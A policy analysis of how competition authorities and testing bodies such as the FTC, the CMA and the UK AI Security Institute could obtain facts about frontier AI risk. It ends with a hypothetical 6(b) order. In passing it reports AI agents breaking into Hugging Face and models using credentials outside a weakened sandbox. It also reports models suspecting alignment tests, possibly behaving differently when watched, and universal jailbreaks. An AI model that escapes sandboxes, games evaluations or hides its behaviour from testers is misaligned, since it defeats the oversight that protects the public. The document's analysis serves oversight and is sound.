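California and New York both apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation in New York and for each violation in California. For companies of this size, the embarrassment of a public case would matter more than the fine.

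California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some of the most capable models in the world may now fall outside that definition if, as Kaplan wrote in December, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above that threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

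The definition of an incident is also narrow. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the year's best-known loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report under this law. The definition should be broadened to cover such cases.

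The law is more useful on internal models. Every three months by default, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. No other American law in force in 2026 appears to require this. But the office receives only the summary, and the law does not give it a team to check the developer's work.

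Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, may fill part of that gap, since an outsider would have to look at what the company has done. Their value will depend on whether auditors examine test results and logs or only confirm that the company has a policy and has followed it.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute has tested leading models since 2023 without any power to require access to them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) summarises the institute's first public overview, which draws on two years of work. The tests covered cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and models' influence on people.

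Tests can reveal weaknesses and improvements in a model's safeguards that policy documents would not. A developer can truthfully state that its model refuses dangerous requests and describe the filters it uses, even if testers can still defeat those safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, for every system they tested. But the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

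Tests can also reveal abilities that are hard to judge from a developer's description. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at exploiting software flaws, a decision some people dismissed as publicity. In an evaluation that Ball and Frazier mention, the institute found that the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours.

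Testing models has an advantage over a compulsory order because the institute can produce a result the developer never had. It can also run the same test on several companies' models, while developers' own figures often come from different tests.

When access is voluntary, developers can decide which model to submit, how early, and whether testers see its reasoning or can switch off its safeguards. A developer that expects a bad result can delay or decline. The large developers have kept cooperating, which has limited this problem, but a newcomer with a dangerous model might refuse.

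Testing also carries risks, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. A government that tests models without their usual safeguards needs a better barrier between the test and the internet than two leading AI companies had. If it takes copies of the weights, it creates another place someone could steal them from. Sending evaluators to the developer, as the AI Office is considering, would be safer in most cases.

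### A competition authority that can require tests

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can already require a company with strategic market status to carry out a specified demonstration or test, and to vary its usual conduct to produce information. It might, for instance, tell a search company to show two versions of a page to different users and measure what they choose. The CMA can also require a report by a skilled person, an outside expert whom the company must assist.

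Parliament gave the CMA this power because documents reveal too little about how an algorithm treats people. A company may not know whether a change to its ranking system harms a rival, and a general description of the system would not show whether it does. Documents also reveal too little about a frontier model, because its developer cannot determine from its design how it will behave.

The power covers only a limited part of AI. The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025, and Google and Apple in mobile platforms later that month. The search designation includes Google's AI-generated answers, but at the time the CMA left out the Gemini assistant. Under this designation, the CMA could make Google test how AI answers in search affect publishers or mislead users, but not whether an unreleased Gemini model can plan a cyberattack.

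To use the power on OpenAI or Anthropic, the CMA would first have to find that the company had substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity linked to the UK. That is hard to show in a market where the leading model changes every few months. A dangerous model can also come from a company with no market power. The test power is therefore a useful precedent for legislators, who could give a safety body a similar one, but not a practical way for the CMA to examine frontier risks now.

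### When a model suspects a test

Testers assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) weakens this assumption by reporting that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, for example by sabotaging a task or evading monitoring.

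The 96% figure does not show how often the model changed its behaviour, because it may have considered that it was being tested and then acted as it would have anyway. Evaluators would also need to know how often it suspects a test during ordinary work. A model that always suspects a test would have little reason to delay bad behaviour, but one that can tell tests from real use could pass every test and still be dangerous.

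Tests could provide much less evidence if a model suspects it is being tested. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no bad behaviour, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. With 1,000 trials, the limit is 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of those trials and would behave well in them regardless, only the other 40 provide evidence of its unguarded behaviour, and the limit rises to 3/40, or 7.5%. Even this is optimistic, because a model may suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

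Anthropic's own results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This may be a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

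Tests of ability are less affected when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that completes a 32-step attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the setting. A failure is less informative, since a model that suspected a test might hold back on purpose. The doubt therefore applies mainly to reassuring results, which are the ones a developer most wants to cite before a release.

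UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing a model before deployment from monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Records from ordinary use should be less distorted than results from a staged test, because the model was doing real work. Those records belong to the developer, so an official has to ask for them.

### What each method can obtain

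The table applies the three methods to the facts that developers hold. The column on general inquiries assumes that the authority can compel answers and has a legal basis for the question.

| Fact | Standing reports | Government tests | General inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of model evaluations | The developer's own results or a summary | New, independent results for a few models | Past results, thresholds, and who approved release |
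| Safeguards | A description | How long they withstand an attack | Failures in use, and safeguards the company rejected |
| Incidents | Those the company notices and that meet the definition | Behaviour that might cause one | Near misses, ignored warnings, and how staff searched for incidents |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Risk summaries in California; disputed in the EU | Only with the developer's cooperation or a clear legal power | How much work the models do, and who supervises it |
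| Security of weights | Policies and reported breaches | Little, unless officials also test the company's own systems | Policies, known weaknesses, and access by partners |
| Training compute | A figure for each model, if the law asks | Nothing reliable | Records for past models, on one definition |

A standing reporting duty is clearly faster than an inquiry, and a test is better than either for finding out what a model can do. A general inquiry is strongest at establishing what happened in the past and why, such as why a company dropped a safeguard in 2025 or what its staff knew before an alert.

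A 6(b) order can also go to almost any business, whereas Article 91 covers only the providers of models and the state laws cover only developers. Neither would let an official question Irregular, the testing partner that shared in the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's incidents, or a cloud company whose staff can see a developer's methods. In the EU, the AI Office would have to get such facts from the developer or ask the other company to provide them voluntarily.

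An inquiry could also improve the standing duties. After the FTC's study of generic drugs, Congress required companies to file the kinds of agreements that the study had shown to matter. A study of incidents at frontier developers could similarly help improve the laws in California and New York. It would collect every case in which staff stopped a test or considered stopping one, and count how many the legal definition of an incident would have covered.

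## Arguments for and against using the competition model

The case for using general inquiries to learn about severe AI risk depends on five premises:

1. AI firms hold facts that bear on severe risk.
2. They will not disclose enough of these facts unasked.
3. Compulsory questions would bring the facts out.
4. Officials could interpret the answers in time.
5. The findings would lead to action.

Different authors defend different premises, and most of these authors do not have competition authorities in mind. The full argument needs all five premises. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33% (0.8⁵). But some of the premises are more likely than that, and an inquiry can still be useful when one of them is only partly true.

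### What firms know

The first premise has wide support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, concludes that frontier developers have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers usually share only limited information about their training data.

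The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. When a company releases a product, users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that an internal model produces no such signals, although it may run with fewer safeguards and be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Competition authorities often learn of problems from customers and rivals, who would not know about a problem with an internal model.

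However, AI companies may not know the decisive facts themselves. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues argues that developers alone cannot fully understand their technology. It also draws on the history of tobacco and oil, where companies did know about the harms. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly cast doubt on the evidence, and ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy. An order for internal research would have exposed this knowledge decades earlier. But the report warns against assuming that AI companies have the same motives.

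*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that often nobody collects information about what happens when people use AI in real settings, even when the developer runs the product itself. Anthropic had a similar gap in its knowledge of its own tests, and did not discover its January 2026 break-in until August.

An order cannot fill such gaps, but it lets officials compare what companies have found, and one company may have found a danger that the others missed. The first premise is therefore strong for test results, warnings and decisions, but much weaker for a model's effects on the outside world.

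### Whether firms would disclose enough unasked

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that Microsoft never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind Bing Chat's threats to users in February 2023. It would have helped other researchers but was not in Microsoft's public relations interests. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index in which developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' impact on society.

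Those scores are now two years old, and some companies have become more open. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their models' break-ins before the FTC sent its demands. On 29 September 2026, technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House. News of the FTC's investigation came a day later (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

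Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions intellectual property, competition and security as reasons for withholding details of training data. These are good arguments against requiring companies to publish everything, but weaker ones against requiring them to answer an authority in confidence.

Voluntary disclosure works worst for the companies that most need watching, since a careless developer can stay silent. Even in the 2026 incidents, the first public report came from a victim, Hugging Face. A voluntary standard would help, but companies might disclose only what it lists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which proposes a list of information about internal models, acknowledges this risk. An authority that can ask follow-up questions could request information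 beyond the list.

The second premise is therefore sound for failures and near misses, but less convincing for impressive capabilities, which companies have commercial reasons to advertise.

### Whether compulsion would bring the facts out

The Institute for Law & AI's memo on existing authorities supports a limited form of the third premise. It argues that 6(b) studies could help the government track the creation of frontier models. It counts these studies among the FTC's consumer protection powers, and considers it "somewhat likely" that those powers will play some part in the tracking.

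#### Knowing what to ask, and whom

Kwon and Casper object that a power to demand information is useful only to officials who already know what to request and from whom. They discuss the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced AI. But the department would first have to know which companies the law covered, and that depends on facts such as training compute. It could not demand those facts from a company until it had established that the law applied.

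The competition model largely avoids this circular problem. Section 6(b) applies to almost any business, whatever the size of its models, so the FTC could ask a company whether it has a powerful internal model. It could also ask cloud providers which customers use enough computing power to train one. The FTC would still need to think of the right questions, but it could begin by requesting a list of models and their uses, then ask about the ones that look most dangerous.

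#### Writing less down

Compelling companies to provide evidence could also lead them to keep worse records. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in a lawsuit. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California appeal decision, as an example of a company losing a case after discussing risks in writing.

There is also evidence that official demands have this effect. Texas, and later the FTC, made broad demands for records from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the news media. *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), an order from the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, repeats an earlier finding that the group responded to the Texas demand by having "reasonably altered its behavior to avoid creating evidence" that it might have to hand over.

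AI developers could react in the same way, or have lawyers commission their safety tests in the hope of keeping the results confidential. In American law, legal privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. But the law gives some protection to material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, and a dispute over which tests qualify could take months.

Casper and colleagues propose making the records compulsory. If every developer had to document its risk assessments, and courts could compare them across companies, a company with sparse records would look negligent. This is a good answer, but it mostly requires new law. A 6(b) order can require a company to describe past tests, but it probably cannot make the company's staff write down their doubts about future ones.

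An authority can reduce the problem by asking for automatically generated records, such as test scores and transcripts of what models did. Such records revealed Anthropic's break-ins when no employee had written a memo about them. Developers also need these records for their own research, which would suffer if they stopped keeping them.

#### Gaming the answers

Companies may also prepare for an inquiry's questions in ways that mislead it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI firms to banks, which tend to game the stress tests that regulators use to check their finances, and suggests that AI firms might have considerable leeway to manipulate what they share. Competition authorities have some experience with this, and can put the same question to a company's partners and compare the answers with documents written before the inquiry began. They have much less experience of judging whether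 a developer has chosen an easy safety test.

### Whether officials could interpret the answers in time

*An Economy of AI Agents* contrasts AI with fields where regulators routinely see confidential information. Tax officials can demand financial records, and antitrust officials can subpoena commercial ones, because the government has already decided what firms must do. Governments have yet to decide whether and how to regulate modern AI. This is less of an obstacle for a general inquiry, which an authority can open because it does not yet know what the rules should be.

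But officials still need a way to tell a good answer from a bad one. An economist can compare a price with the cost of production, whereas nobody has an equally settled benchmark for judging a model that helps novices with 30% of the steps in a dangerous biology task.

Models also change during an inquiry. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may differ substantially from the one assessed. The problem would be worse in a typical market inquiry, which takes more than a year, unless officials focused on how the company decides when to test again.

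Kwon and Casper answer the doubts about expertise by pointing to other industries. In nuclear power, for example, federal inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. This shows that officials can oversee complicated technology, but nuclear inspectors are permanent specialists. A competition authority that assembles a team for one study would struggle to match their expertise.

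Hiring experts could help. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Defense Production Act lets agency heads recruit people outside the normal civil service system and pay them more. The Act also allows a reserve of outside executives who could join the government in an emergency, although no unit is currently active. The memo concerns bodies such as the Department of Commerce's export control bureau, so the FTC might have to borrow any experts hired this way. The fourth premise is probably the weakest for a competition authority working alone.

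### Whether findings would lead to action

Public evidence often fails to produce quick action. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. The US Surgeon General formally accepted the link in 1964, but the first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. The largest tobacco companies did not reach their main settlement with the states until 1998, with payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

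A study can delay action. Casper and colleagues argue that industries facing regulation have repeatedly called for more research to postpone it. A government that did not want to regulate AI could announce an inquiry and then reject every proposal until the inquiry was over.

Casper and colleagues would avoid this by separating two kinds of rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them document risks and report incidents. It produces the missing evidence, so uncertainty is a reason to adopt it sooner. They list 15 goals for process regulation. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully achieved nine, and the US and UK one each.

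Developers may worry that gathering evidence will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. This is mostly right, but a selective leak or an alarming headline can also persuade people, so an authority should publish enough context for readers to judge its findings.

California provides a more encouraging example than tobacco. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence and requested the report by Bommasani and colleagues. They published it in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The law's transparency requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protections correspond closely to measures discussed in the report. Legislators had already passed SB 1047, so the report was not the only cause of SB 53.

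The California researchers could not compel anyone to answer, yet public evidence was evidently enough to justify new reporting duties. Confidential evidence would matter more for harder decisions, such as what test result should prevent a company from releasing a model. The fifth premise is therefore plausible when an inquiry is tied to a particular decision, but doubtful when its only planned outcome is a report.

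### How severe AI risks differ from market problems

Even if all five premises hold, methods that suit markets may not suit disasters.

#### Future events

Competition authorities usually study conduct that has already affected customers, but past outcomes may give little warning of a severe AI accident. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of disaster on each flight were 28%, nine safe flights in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

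Before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal tenth flight, an inquiry could have found real cause for concern by asking for engineers' warnings, whereas the results of earlier flights alone would have been reassuring. For AI, this is an argument for asking about near misses, rejected safeguards and staff concerns as well as harms that have already occurred.

#### Irreversible losses

Companies can often compensate customers if an authority discovers overcharging late, but they cannot meaningfully compensate the victims of a pandemic, so it is worth acting on weaker evidence of that risk. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a British study of climate change, which estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of global output a year, while inaction could cost 5% or more.

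An inquiry could be worth its cost even if it had only a small chance of success. Suppose it costs the government and companies $50 million in total, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The inquiry would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of the disaster by one in 20,000 ($50 million ÷ $1 trillion). These figures are only illustrative, and similar arithmetic would justify almost any cheap precaution, so the calculation does not show that an inquiry is a better use of the money than testing models.

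#### Hazardous files

Competition authorities are used to protecting commercial secrets, which can cost a company a great deal of money if they leak. But a leaked method for making a pathogen could kill people, and a court order could not undo the leak. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that reviewing frontier AI would require secure facilities and qualified staff.

An authority can reduce this danger by collecting less information. It could ask which biological tests a company ran, what the scores were, and how the company responded, without requesting the instructions the model produced. If officials needed to see the dangerous material, they could read it at the company or leave that work to a body with secure premises.

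#### Developers abroad

Bommasani and colleagues named eight developers as examples of companies with frontier models in March 2025, and three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, are Chinese. American or British officials might have legal grounds to question a Chinese company that sells to their citizens, but they could do little to force its headquarters to open internal files. An inquiry could therefore describe domestic developers in detail while missing an equally dangerous model abroad.

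A domestic inquiry would still have some value because many leading developers are American. But its findings should not be used to make claims about the whole world. Governments would need allies or an international agreement to fill the gaps.

#### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run copies without telling the developer, and no authority can recall them all. Questions about safety testing are therefore most useful before release. Bommasani and colleagues suggest looking after release to the platforms where people download and run models, because the developer may be unable to track how its model is used. The power to question almost any business is useful here too, because it covers these platforms, although download numbers show little about what people do with a model.

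The 2024 transparency index found that open-weight developers were more transparent on average, especially about how they build their models. A competition authority would favour open models because they help new companies, and it would need to keep that preference from affecting its judgement of whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

### Political misuse and the Media Matters case

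Officials who have a broad power to ask questions can use it against people they dislike. The litigation between Media Matters and the FTC shows how this might happen and what courts can do about it.

In November 2023, Media Matters reported that companies' advertisements on the social network X had appeared next to antisemitic posts, and that X's owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued Media Matters. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded records from Media Matters, but federal courts blocked the demands as likely retaliation for protected speech.

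In late 2024, Ferguson was seeking to become the FTC's chairman and promised to investigate advertiser boycotts. After he became chairman, the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page civil investigative demand on 20 May 2025, covering 20 categories of information, including the group's editorial methods, budgets and communications with other organisations.

#### The rulings

Media Matters sued the FTC in June. On 15 August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand while the case proceeds, finding that it was probably retaliation. On 23 October, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending her injunction.

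The majority pointed to the breadth of the civil investigative demand, Ferguson's statements, and hostile comments about Media Matters by people who later joined the FTC's senior staff. It also noted that the FTC had not stated, as the law requires, what conduct was under investigation and which law that conduct may have broken. The FTC had attached only a generic resolution, adopted 16 months before Media Matters published its article. It added some explanation seven weeks after sending the demand, by which time Media Matters had sued.

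The ruling was preliminary, and the majority stressed that the facts were unusual and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". Judge Justin Walker dissented. The demand was one of 17 in an investigation into whether advertisers had illegally coordinated boycotts, and the record contained no earlier statement about Media Matters by any FTC decision-maker. These are reasonable points in the FTC's favour, but the majority observed that the agency had not shown that its other demands were equally broad.

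#### How the case ended

The appeal court heard full argument on 13 April 2026, according to *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, a case page by the ACLU of D.C., which supported Media Matters. The FTC withdrew the demand later that month. The Washington Times (2026) dates the court filing to 20 April, but the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025, since updated) gives 16 April.

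The FTC said that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the issues. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the FTC also dropped its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which both rate news sites. In a statement, Media Matters suggested that the FTC feared a bad precedent after the hearing.

Media Matters ended its lawsuit on 4 May. Under the settlement, the FTC agreed never to send Media Matters a substantially similar demand and confirmed that the organisation was not the target of an investigation. The D.C. Circuit therefore never decided whether the original demand was retaliation.

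Days before the settlement, the US Supreme Court unanimously recognised in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* that subpoenas can harm rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *Federal Trade Commission Agrees To Permanently End Administrative Investigation of Nonprofit* (2026), a commentary by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, welcomes both outcomes and argues that investigations can punish organisations through cost and delay alone. NewsGuard, for instance, had produced more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten work sessions before the FTC withdrew its demand.

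#### What it means for an AI inquiry

Most questions about safety tests have little to do with speech, so a well-drafted order to AI developers should be much easier to defend. But developers also take political positions, and Anthropic could use the Media Matters rulings to challenge an order that singled it out for its views on safety.

In one respect, a 6(b) order offers less protection than the demand to Media Matters did. The FTC has no suspected violation to name in a general inquiry, so officials could more easily hide a political motive behind a broad purpose. Recipients could still go to court. The coal and steel companies in *Claire Furnace* had to wait for the government to sue, but the D.C. Circuit held that this rule was unlikely to stop a recipient that could show present harm to its free speech.

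The court's reasoning suggests several safeguards. The FTC should publish its purpose and questions, send the same core questions to all comparable developers, and explain any differences. It should not ask about lobbying, public statements about policy or contacts with journalists unless it can show why it needs that information. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation puts most weight on early access to the courts. This could give developers another way to delay an inquiry, so judges should hear objections to particular questions while the company answers the rest.

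Safeguards should also cover independent evaluators such as METR. Some of Media Matters' partners reduced or ended contact with it after it came under investigation, and researchers might likewise avoid an evaluator that is being investigated.

### Which institution should hold the power

The FTC has the advantage of being able to act now. Competition authorities also know how to question many firms at once, and they understand commercial pressure. One such pressure, described by Kwon and Casper, is that securing a powerful internal model costs money and slows its deployment, while the company that deploys first may gain a growing lead over its rivals. Because competition authorities study incentives, they are well placed to find out whether developers are skimping on security for this reason.

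The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the FTC is suited to the most serious risks. It cites commentators who think the agency's power over unfair practices would be an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development. It also warns that the FTC's increasingly divisive reputation could make AI safety a partisan issue. Both criticisms are persuasive, and the Media Matters case has strengthened the second.

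#### Rivalry and cooperation on safety

A competition authority wants companies to compete independently, but safety may require them to share warnings, agree on standards or even slow down together. The Institute for Law & AI's memo attributes a lack of safety cooperation between labs to fear of antitrust enforcement. It suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements for the national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits.

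The memo's examples range from sharing information about dangerous capabilities to agreeing on a pace for increasing the size of training runs. Sharing such information should concern few competition lawyers, but agreeing on a pace is much closer to forming a cartel because rivals would be jointly limiting what they produce, even if their purpose was to prevent a catastrophe.

Fear of antitrust law has not stopped all cooperation on safety; OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in 2025. Authorities can also have good reason to be suspicious of such cooperation, because leading companies could use a safety agreement to keep out new rivals. But developers will be reluctant to describe their joint safety work to an agency that might sue them over it. Before asking about this work, the authority should state which kinds of cooperation it considers lawful.

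#### A specialist body

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes dedicated regulation instead. Companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their physical and computer security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs, and share safety test results. Only developers that accepted oversight could train potentially risky frontier models.

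This would solve the problem of legal purpose, and a permanent regulator could build expertise. But it would require legislation, and the proposal depends on a compute threshold, which could miss capable models trained below it. The proposal also assumes that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, which is hard to reconcile with the pace of releases in late 2026.

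A competition authority and a specialist body could divide the work. Bommasani and colleagues mention the CMA's early steps towards market surveillance as one way to learn how AI affects society after release. A competition authority is a natural choice for that and for studying partnerships and commercial incentives. The specialist body should handle dangerous test results, model security and internal models. Its power to demand answers should extend to suppliers, testing partners and cloud companies, as the FTC's does.

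The EU already has much of this arrangement in its AI Office. In the United States, the FTC could use section 6(b), with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while Congress considers a specialist power. In the UK, giving the AI Security Institute its own statutory power to demand information would be better than stretching the CMA's remit to cover weapons and loss of control.

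## A worked example: an information order on frontier AI risk

The FTC does not appear to have sent any company a 6(b) order about the gravest risks of frontier AI. The order below is hypothetical, including its respondents, questions and dates. It shows what officials would have to decide before sending a real one, and where a company could get away with telling them very little.

### The resolution

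The FTC publishes sample copies of its 6(b) orders, and the two it has used for AI companies make a good template. Each company receives a resolution stating what the commissioners want to study, and an order containing specifications, definitions and instructions. In the chatbot study, companies also received a cover letter from Tabor (2025), the agency's secretary, who asked for a phone call within 15 days and offered to consider anything else the company thought relevant.

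In 2024 the FTC described the scope of its partnerships study in a single sentence. Its more careful 2025 *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* describes the agency as a "vigilant competition watchman and protector of consumers", cites media reports that companies had released companion chatbots without adequate checks, and gives examples of possible harm to children. An order on frontier AI should follow this longer form, because the D.C. Circuit counted a generic resolution against the FTC in the Media Matters case.

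The scope of the hypothetical study might read: "To collect information from selected companies that develop, host or test general-purpose AI models about how they test those models, respond to incidents and describe the models' safety to customers." The commissioners would then give market reasons for the study, such as customers' reliance on safety claims, the hijacked accounts at Hugging Face, and the lead a developer could gain from an unreleased model.

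Ferguson would probably insist on such reasons. In *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, Koenig (2026) reports on Ferguson's testimony to lawmakers that April. In a commentary, *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), a law firm expects the FTC to stay within its existing powers and look to Congress for wider rules on AI.

### Nine respondents

With nine respondents, the FTC stays below the ten-person threshold for clearance, as it did in 2020. The Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Orders to Nine Social Media and Video Streaming Services* lists Amazon, ByteDance, Discord, Facebook, Reddit, Snap, Twitter, WhatsApp and YouTube as the recipients of that year's orders.

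The hypothetical order goes to nine respondents. Seven are developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply other developers with computing power, so they can report on their partners as well as themselves. The other two respondents are Hugging Face and Irregular, which is Anthropic's testing partner.

METR would be useful too, but it would be the tenth recipient, and even a voluntary request counts if the questions are identical. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011), however, a request to a single person generally does not count, so staff could write METR a separate letter with different questions.

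The count covers any 12-month period, so a new developer emerging in the spring could not receive the same questions until the following year. It also includes separately incorporated subsidiaries if the company is likely to pass the questions on to them. This may be why the FTC, in both sample orders, tells companies not to seek answers from such subsidiaries and to provide only what they already hold or can reach through a shared database. With that instruction, an order to Google, whose main AI laboratory is based in London, might miss any test records that a British subsidiary kept on its own systems.

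The presumption about orders to a "substantial majority of an industry" is harder to avoid, because these seven developers account for most American frontier AI development. The resolution should therefore refer to the AI industry as a whole, not the "frontier AI industry". If the agency's lawyers thought a judge would not accept this definition, the agency could question four developers first and seek clearance to question the rest.

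### Definitions, instructions and certification

Many of the FTC's standard terms would work well. In the chatbot order, the FTC defined "Describe in Detail" to include every material change during the period, with its date and the reasons for it. A company therefore cannot describe its current testing policy and leave out a stricter one it had last year.

Other terms need changing. Under the FTC's 2024 order, any word a company found vague took the company's usual meaning. This is a poor rule for "incident", because a company may use that word only for events it already considers serious. The new order should define an incident by what happened. The FTC also asked mostly for documents written by or for senior management, which it defined broadly enough to include a "Chief Neural Network Officer". But at OpenAI, on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June,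 so an order about safety has to cover their records too.

The 2024 order required companies to explain how they searched their files and to let FTC staff see random samples of what the search had excluded. Such samples are a weak check on rare events. If a company's search excludes 10 million transcripts and staff read a random 3,000 of them without finding an incident, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% contain one. That still leaves room for up to nearly 10,000 transcripts with incidents. Staff should also ask the company to run its search on transcripts of known incidents to see whether it finds them.

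Under both sample orders, the official who swears to the report must have prepared it or supervised its preparation. That person may well be a lawyer who would not notice a missing test, so the head of model evaluations should sign too.

OpenAI and Anthropic could refer to answers they have already given in the FTC's enforcement investigation, as the 2025 order allows. They would also be cautious, because the same agency is already investigating them. The FTC does not use answers to a 6(b) study for law enforcement, but a study can inform later cases (DLA Piper, 2025).

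### The eight specifications

The specifications cover the period from 1 January 2025 until the company has answered in full. Irregular and Hugging Face would answer only those that apply to them.

1. Incidents and near misses. List every occasion on which a model used a system, account or network without permission, or on which anyone proposed stopping a test because of a model's behaviour. Give the dates of the event, the first warning and the decision. The best sources are alert logs and the messages of staff on call. A company that has barely looked can truthfully reply that it knows of no incidents, so it must also state which records it searched and which it did not.
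2. Internal use of unreleased models. List every model more capable than your best public one, when staff began using it, what work it does, and what it can do without a person's approval. Access logs and permission settings would show this. "Our models assist researchers under human oversight" could be true and tell the FTC almost nothing. The company should therefore state how many code changes nobody reviewed and how many training runs a model started.
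3. Evaluation results. For each model, give the results of every test for help with weapons or cyberattacks and for evading human control. Include the date, the exact version, the result you had decided in advance would be unacceptable, and whether safeguards were on. The internal results database would be more useful than a published summary. A company could report good scores from an early version, but the FTC could spot this by comparing the dates of the tests with the date of release.
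4. Tests planned but not run. List every safety test that anyone proposed in writing and that you cancelled, shortened or postponed until after release, with the reason. Draft test plans and budget requests would answer this. If the FTC asked only about "planned" tests, a company could reply that it had never approved the plan.
5. Safeguard changes before release. List every safeguard you added, weakened or removed in the 60 days before each release, with test results from before and after. The answer is in the change history of the company's filters and in its release approvals. A company might truthfully write that it continually refines its safeguards to improve the user's experience. It would reveal more by stating how often the model refused one fixed set of dangerous requests before and after each change.
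6. Authority to stop a release. Give the job title of everyone who can stop or delay a release, and describe each occasion on which someone asked them to. Sign-off records and board minutes would answer this. An organisation chart may show an impressive safety committee that has never delayed anything, which is why the FTC needs the individual cases.
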